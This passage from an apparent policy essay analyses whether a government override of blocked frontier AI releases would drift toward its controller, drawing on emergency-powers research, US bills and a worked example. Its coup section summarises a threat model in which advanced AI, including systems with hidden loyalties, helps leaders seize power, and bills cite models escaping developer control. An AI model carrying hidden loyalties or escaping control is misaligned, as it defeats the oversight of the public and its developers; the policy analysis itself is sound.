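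The five-vote rule on the US committee is a weaker restraint, because the president can dismiss the officials who hold six of the seven votes. The committee granted the owl exemption on a split vote and the Gulf exemption unanimously.

Requiring approval from a separate institution may not make emergency powers safer. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) studied 853 declarations of emergency and judged 115 of them (13%) to be unlawful. Declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where the constitution required a second chamber of parliament to approve them.

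This does not show that second chambers encourage lawbreaking. Each additional requirement is another rule a government can break, so the same conduct could be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. The pattern would also appear if leaders skipped votes they expected to lose. In either case, an extra approval restrains a government only if ignoring it has consequences.

### A holder independent of the controller

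Holders whom the controller cannot easily replace should be freer to refuse. This feature comes last because the evidence on it is thin, not because it has clearly failed. In the four powers outside AI, the controller appoints nearly all the people who decide and can usually remove them or decline to reappoint them, so there is almost no variation to compare. Germany is slight evidence that independence isn't necessary, since the chancellor can have the minister dismissed at any time and the override has still stayed rare.

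The closest examples of independence are in AI. Anthropic needs approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust for some decisions, and the European Commission can make a national regulator withdraw an authorisation under the AI Act. There is no public record of the Trust blocking a release, and the Commission has had no authorisations to review. Independence would deserve to rank higher among the design features if either body refused something the company or government badly wanted and the refusal held.

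Formal independence may also fail under pressure, as it did when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and soon took him back. In Germany's E.ON case, the separation was weaker because Werner Müller's own subordinate decided in his place.

### States of emergency across countries

Seven cases are too few to show whether discretionary powers usually grow. Studies of states of emergency cover many more cases, and they do not depend on someone noticing that a power had expanded. Emergency powers differ from overrides because they loosen many constraints on a government at once instead of setting aside one decision, but both let leaders escape ordinary limits by citing a broad public need.

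According to *State of Emergency* (2024), a book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, nine out of ten constitutions provide for emergencies, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019. In early May 2020, during the pandemic, 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency.

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), covered the same number of countries and the same years but put the figure at 59%. Both versions found a higher risk, but the size of the increase evidently depends on how the researchers set up the analysis.

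They measured democracy with data from the Varieties of Democracy Institute, which collects assessments from more than 3,000 country experts. In a summary of the earlier version, Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), they counted 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. They accounted for other influences such as economic development and inequality.

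A 75% increase in risk can still leave the risk small. If a democracy normally had a 2% chance of starting to erode in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 3.5%, and most emergencies would pass without lasting damage. Lührmann and Rooney also report that 86% of democracies collapsed when a significant decline coincided with an emergency. Their summary doesn't include the same figure for declines without an emergency, so we can't tell from it whether emergencies made collapse more likely.

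Showing that emergencies cause the damage is harder. A coup attempt or a violent uprising can both lead to an emergency and harm democracy directly. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a first step, but might have found another way without it. The experts who rate democracy also know when a government has declared an emergency, which could affect their ratings. Lührmann and Rooney partly acknowledge the problem in their earlier version, where they compare emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness and may also make the illness worse.

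Case studies of countries where things went wrong can show how leaders exploit emergency powers, but not how often they give them up. Work by the Israel Democracy Institute, for example, describes the use of emergency powers in Narendra Modi's India and the rapid decline of democracy in Viktor Orbán's Hungary.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, found that governments declared emergencies more often after natural disasters when declaring one was easier, but found no such pattern after political turmoil. How easy it is to declare an emergency depends on who can do it, whose consent they need and which reasons the constitution accepts.

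This suggests that procedural hurdles have less effect when a government feels threatened, which is also when it is likely to be most tempted to misuse an emergency. A more innocent explanation is that serious unrest leads to a declaration under almost any rules, whereas governments have more choice about how to respond to a flood. The two economists also found that countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with them. The evidence is descriptive, so other differences between the countries may explain the result, but it counts against the idea that a state can avoid emergency rule by leaving it out of the constitution.

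## Whether an override for AI releases would drift toward its controller

American law has no permitting override for frontier models because no government evaluator can refuse a release. To judge how such an override would work in practice, suppose a legislature creates both powers. A government evaluator tests every frontier model and may block its release if the danger exceeds a legal limit. A second body may then permit a blocked release if it thinks doing so is in the public interest.

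### What each controller stands to gain

The direction of any drift depends on who controls the second body.

| Controller | Possible gains from a release | Possible gains from a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| President | Credit for growth and a lead over rival states; a new tool for the armed forces; a grateful company | Leverage over a company that still wants permission |
| Economics minister | Investment and jobs; approval from the head of government | The evaluator takes the blame for lost business |
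| Independent commission | Goodwill in an industry where members may later work | No responsibility for a disaster |
| Company board | Revenue and a head start on competitors | Less risk of lawsuits and tighter regulation |

A board's interest is the easiest to predict, since it will usually want the release. Some company policies already let an executive overrule safety staff. A commission whose members nobody can dismiss in effect controls itself, and it would probably lean against release. The public would notice a disaster caused by a model the commission had allowed, but few people would notice a medical discovery that a blocked model would have made. The commission might therefore stop using its override.

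A president can gain from allowing a release or from delaying it, depending on the company. If the override drifted toward a president's interests, companies on good terms with the White House would get permission and the others would face delays, so the number of releases would not necessarily rise. The favoured companies would change after an election. A minister's incentives are similar but weaker, since the head of government can dismiss a minister who helps the wrong company.

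### The case for expecting drift

The argument that an override would drift toward its controller starts with the secrecy of the evidence. An evaluator who refuses a model because it helped testers design a pathogen cannot publish those tests in full. The Commerce Department did not publish its June 2026 letter to Anthropic either, and Hoefer noted in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that this made it hard to tell which theory of control officials were applying. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained about opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). If the evidence for a refusal is secret, much of the evidence for overriding it will be too, and voters will have to trust the president's word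 that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Independent experts could check that claim, but many qualified people work for the developers or for the government. Hoefer, a lobbyist who specialises in AI, also doubts whether the agencies can judge if a model gives an adversary anything new, because this requires up-to-date knowledge of every other model. He expects them to drift towards controlling any model with a sensitive capability, because the presence of a capability is easier to establish. With a permitting override, the same ignorance could loosen control instead. A company would argue that rival models can already do whatever the evaluator fears, and a minister who cannot check might well accept this.

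Rivalry with other states can then always be cited as a reason to approve a release, because a release protects the country's lead if it is ahead and helps it catch up if it is behind. Since this reason applies to every application, it cannot be used to tell good applications from bad ones, which leaves more room for the holder's other interests to influence the decision.

One of those interests arises because the government buys AI. A president might have to decide whether the public may use a model that the armed forces are waiting for, or one whose developer has refused the armed forces' terms, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. German economics ministers ruling on mergers have also had conflicts of interest, but their government does not usually need the merging companies' products to operate.

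Finally, a court may be too slow to matter. A permission could take effect within days, and the company might have replaced the model with a newer one by the time a judge ruled on it.

All these conditions would exist on the day the override began, so they support the prediction that it would serve the president from the start better than the prediction that it would drift. Growth over time needs another mechanism. Hoefer suggests one in which officials decide cases one by one, and each decision becomes a precedent, so that the precedents start to work like a rule before anyone has chosen it. But precedents do not always widen a power, as the two German decisions on saved jobs suggest.

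### The case against

An override for AI releases would have very few applicants. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Reuters had named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models. A minister could read every application personally, unlike the Australian minister, who receives thousands of visa requests a year, and journalists would watch each one.

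Small numbers also make favouritism harder to prove, though. Suppose the evaluator blocks ten equally deserving models over several years, five from companies close to the president and five from others. The president permits four of the first five and two of the other five. This would be weak evidence of bias, because someone who picked six of the ten models at random would favour the friendly companies at least this strongly 26% of the time. Critics would have to rely on the reasons given in each case, which may be secret.

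The companies can also afford good lawyers. Anthropic sued the Pentagon for labeling it a supply-chain risk, and the case was still unresolved in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A company that was refused permission could point in court to a competitor that received it. But a company that expects to need permission for its next model has a good reason not to sue over the current one, and Anthropic did not sue over the June directive.

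Legislators could narrow the standard with capability thresholds. Republican Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute in a listed way, such as by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) is much looser, covering models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety".

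Numerical thresholds limit discretion less than they seem to, because someone still has to forecast how many people would die. The FRONTIER Act requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but leaves unclear whether a 1% chance is material. Thresholds also restrain refusals better than approvals, because they can stop an evaluator from blocking a model over a minor danger but do not limit which benefits a president may count in favour of releasing a dangerous one.

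The best argument for an override is that legislators may abolish or evade a veto that lacks one. Congress weakened the ban on harming endangered species within months of the Tellico Dam ruling. A similar fight could follow from the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, proposes that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligent AI, which includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. If this blocked a model that most voters wanted, politicians would press the regulator to find that the model's range of tasks was too narrow for the ban to apply, or they would repeal the ban. An exception for one model would at least keep the ban in place for later models, which is a reason to create an override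 but not to give it to a president.

### Where mergers and visas are poor guides

How much a court can do after a mistaken release depends on how the company released the model. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can switch it off. Anthropic did so on 12 June and restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Once a company has published the weights, anyone can copy them and run the model, and no court can get the copies back.

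Suppose a wrongly permitted model causes one unit of expected harm a day and a court takes 60 days to overturn the permission. If the company hosts the model, the ruling reduces the expected harm over two years from 730 units to 60, a 92% reduction. If the company published the weights on the first day, the ruling prevents almost none of the harm.

Real cases are less clear-cut, because users may already have learned something dangerous from a hosted model or copied its abilities through distillation. Hoefer writes that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated", which he considers a serious argument for acting before the danger is certain. Published weights may also do less harm as defences improve or better models appear. But review after the event clearly protects much less when the weights are public. The closest comparison among the older powers is the exemption for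 oil drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, because a court could cancel the exemption but could not reverse the extinction of a whale species.

The German comparison also fails because the economics minister cannot use the override to block a competitor's lawful merger. A government with the power both to override a block on an AI release and to order a model's suspension could release one company's model and suspend its rival's. Customers who switched during the suspension might not come back.

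Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has a related worry about the president's voluntary testing scheme, in which officials help choose the partners who get a model early. Tom's Hardware quotes his warning of "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". His concern applies even without a formal override, because an official who can only delay a list of partners can still give a competitor a useful lead.

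### Exclusive access and the risk of a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) present the most serious version of the worry in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. A summary of their report, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to stage a coup with such systems, even in an established democracy.

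The argument is that rulers have so far always depended on other people, who can refuse to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups*, another version of the summary, points out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants. Advanced AI could reduce that dependence in three ways. Leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to them, somebody could give an AI system a hidden loyalty that is hard to detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to dangerous capabilities.

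An override is most likely to concentrate power in the president's hands when it grants exclusive access, letting the government or a few of its contractors use a model that is still refused to the public. This partial permission would also look the most cautious, because it keeps a dangerous model away from criminals. Permitting a full public release may instead spread power, because the president's opponents get the model too, even if the release is dangerous for other reasons.

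A signed permission would help someone planning to overthrow a government, even though they would be willing to act without one. Most of the preparation would happen before the coup, while officials and engineers were still asking whether an instruction was lawful, and the permission would make it harder for them to refuse. The argument is speculative, since no one has staged such a coup, and it depends on AI becoming considerably more capable across several fields.

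It does suggest two limits with fairly small downsides. The override should not let the government keep for itself a model that the evaluator has refused to everyone else, unless a court or a cross-party legislative committee agrees. And nobody should be able to override a refusal based on signs that the model has a hidden loyalty, since the person with that power might be the one the model serves.

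### What the current bills leave open

Several American politicians want the government to be able to stop an AI release. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, have been negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan describes a draft that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published the text or agreed on how much power the government would have. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

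Anthropic also supports such a power and has circulated its own draft bill, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft rely on stop orders, so neither contains the permitting override described above. Both still leave ways for a dangerous model to be released.

| Proposal | What could stop a model | How a dangerous model could still be released |
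|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An order from the commerce secretary | The secretary takes no action |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge's order, at Commerce's request | Commerce makes no request |
| Framework reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology | Nothing after the deadline; the evaluator cannot block | The evaluator objects, or runs out of time |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers must hire a government-licensed evaluator. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The secretary alone then decides whether to issue an emergency order. Section 8 requires the secretary to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions, but not decisions to take no action. The secretary can therefore ignore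 the evaluator's warning without giving a reason, which has the same result as overriding a veto.

The bill's definitions also contain a balancing test. In regular assessments, the evaluator judges whether the company has reduced the danger enough for the model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The definition does not list which benefits count or provide a way to compare, for example, faster software development with a 0.1% chance of 10,000 deaths, which is ten expected deaths. An evaluator hired by the company would therefore apply an open standard, much like Germany's test of economy-wide advantages, before any politician became involved.

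A separate clause excludes risks arising from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If the greatest danger is a government's exclusive use of a model, this clause removes that danger from the bill, though the sponsors may only have wanted to keep the commerce secretary out of military operations.

The FRONTIER Act restrains stop orders better. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the commerce secretary must withdraw it once they are met. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding. The secretary's process would also be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

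The first weak point is that a provisional order can last up to 45 days, and no court may review it until the secretary issues a final order, except on constitutional grounds. The stop order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a secretary could repeat it without a judge examining the evidence. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but that limit would not prevent the first. The second weak point is that whether the exclusivity clause applies depends on the official's reason. A president who cited foreign espionage instead of catastrophic risk could argue that the clause did not apply, and military intelligence was one of the grounds for the June letter.

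Orders can also cover "particular persons or categories of persons". This is useful because a secretary can cut off one dangerous group of users instead of everyone, but it also lets the secretary decide who keeps access.

Anthropic's draft would require the government to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and would bar every agency except Commerce from acting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Its thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people match the FRONTIER Act's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than that bill, CNA reports. He is probably right when it comes to dangerous releases, because going to a judge adds a step before anyone can stop one. But the judge is a real improvement in protecting companies from a president who wants to punish them, and Anthropic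 has an obvious interest in that protection.

Deadlines can work as exceptions too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework in which CAISI, the government's testing office, must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI does not finish in time. German law has the opposite default for late ministerial permissions. A president who wanted quick releases could get them by leaving CAISI short of staff, without overruling it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar complaint about the office that would license evaluators, read incident reports and advise the secretary on emergency orders under that bill.

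Some bills penalise a failure to cooperate instead of a bad test result. U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would fine anyone at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without meeting duties such as giving the government detailed information about it. Warner's bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). At that minimum, a year of fines would total $36.5 million, which a company with billions in revenue might be willing to pay, in effect buying an exemption from the rule.

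*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but that it is still unclear what AI legislation they will pass. Divided government could help with the design of an override, because legislators have more reason to limit a power when a president of the other party will control it, but that president can also veto their bill.

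### One blocked model under two designs

Suppose a company wants to offer a new model online and publish its weights 30 days later. The evaluator finds that one in 40 attempts to get help making a dangerous virus succeeds, and blocks the release. The company replies that a foreign competitor will launch a similar model in two months, that the release would create 3,000 jobs, and that the defence ministry wants to use the model.

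Under the open design, a minister may permit any release that is in the public interest, with no deadline, published opinion or special court procedure. Under the stricter design, the same minister may permit a release on only two grounds:

1. Defenders need the model against a specific threat to life or essential services, and no available model would do.
2. Models already on the market create the same danger, so blocking this one would protect nobody.

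Any permission under the stricter design lasts 90 days and covers only a hosted version. The evaluator, competitors and public-interest groups can all challenge the permission.

| Day | Open design | Stricter design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evaluator blocks the model | Evaluator blocks the model |
| 6 | Minister permits the release | |
| 10 | | Evaluator publishes its opinion, without the dangerous details |
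| 24 | | Minister's deadline; if there is no decision, the refusal stands |
| 31 | | Any permission takes effect, unless someone has challenged it |
| 36 | Company publishes the weights | |
| 52 | | Court's deadline for ruling on a challenge |

Under the open design, the minister can accept all three of the company's reasons. If a court finds a serious error six months later, the weights will have been public for about five months. But the design also prevents an overcautious evaluator from holding back a valuable model for long, and it lets the minister respond to a situation that no legislator foresaw.

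Under the stricter design, the minister has to refuse, because the competitor's model is not yet on the market, jobs are not a listed ground, and the defence ministry has not identified a specific threat. The company can improve its safeguards and return to the evaluator. It can also apply again if the competitor launches first. This is a weakness in the second ground, because each dangerous release makes the next one easier to justify.

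The stricter design is also slower when the minister ought to say yes. Suppose instead that the model would help hospitals and water companies fix 40 serious software flaws a week, and that they face an attack that qualifies under the first ground. Waiting until day 31 instead of day 6 would leave about 140 more flaws unfixed, and a court challenge that lasted until day 52 would raise this to about 260. The law could reduce these numbers by giving named defenders immediate access. But someone would have to choose the defenders, and a minister could fill the list with friends.

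A president who controls the minister has little to defeat in the open design. A phone call would do, and the published decision might say only that the release served the public interest. The stricter design would make the president work harder, but there are several ways around it:

- **Invent a threat.** The minister cites secret intelligence about an imminent attack. A judge with security clearance could read it, but might hesitate to contradict the intelligence services.
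- **Renew the permission.** The minister extends it every 90 days until nobody remembers that it was temporary. Requiring a new opinion from the evaluator each time would make this more embarrassing.
- **Avoid a "release".** The company supplies the model to the government under a contract, which the law may not count as releasing it.
- **Discourage lawsuits.** Competitors drop their challenge in return for contracts or permission for their own models. This is why the evaluator needs its own right to sue.
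- **Replace the evaluator.** The president appoints a new head who finds that the one-in-40 failure rate is acceptable.

Replacing the evaluator is probably the most effective method, because if the evaluator never refuses a release, the minister has nothing to override. The deadlines, listed grounds and court review would never apply, and the official record would show that the override had never been used.
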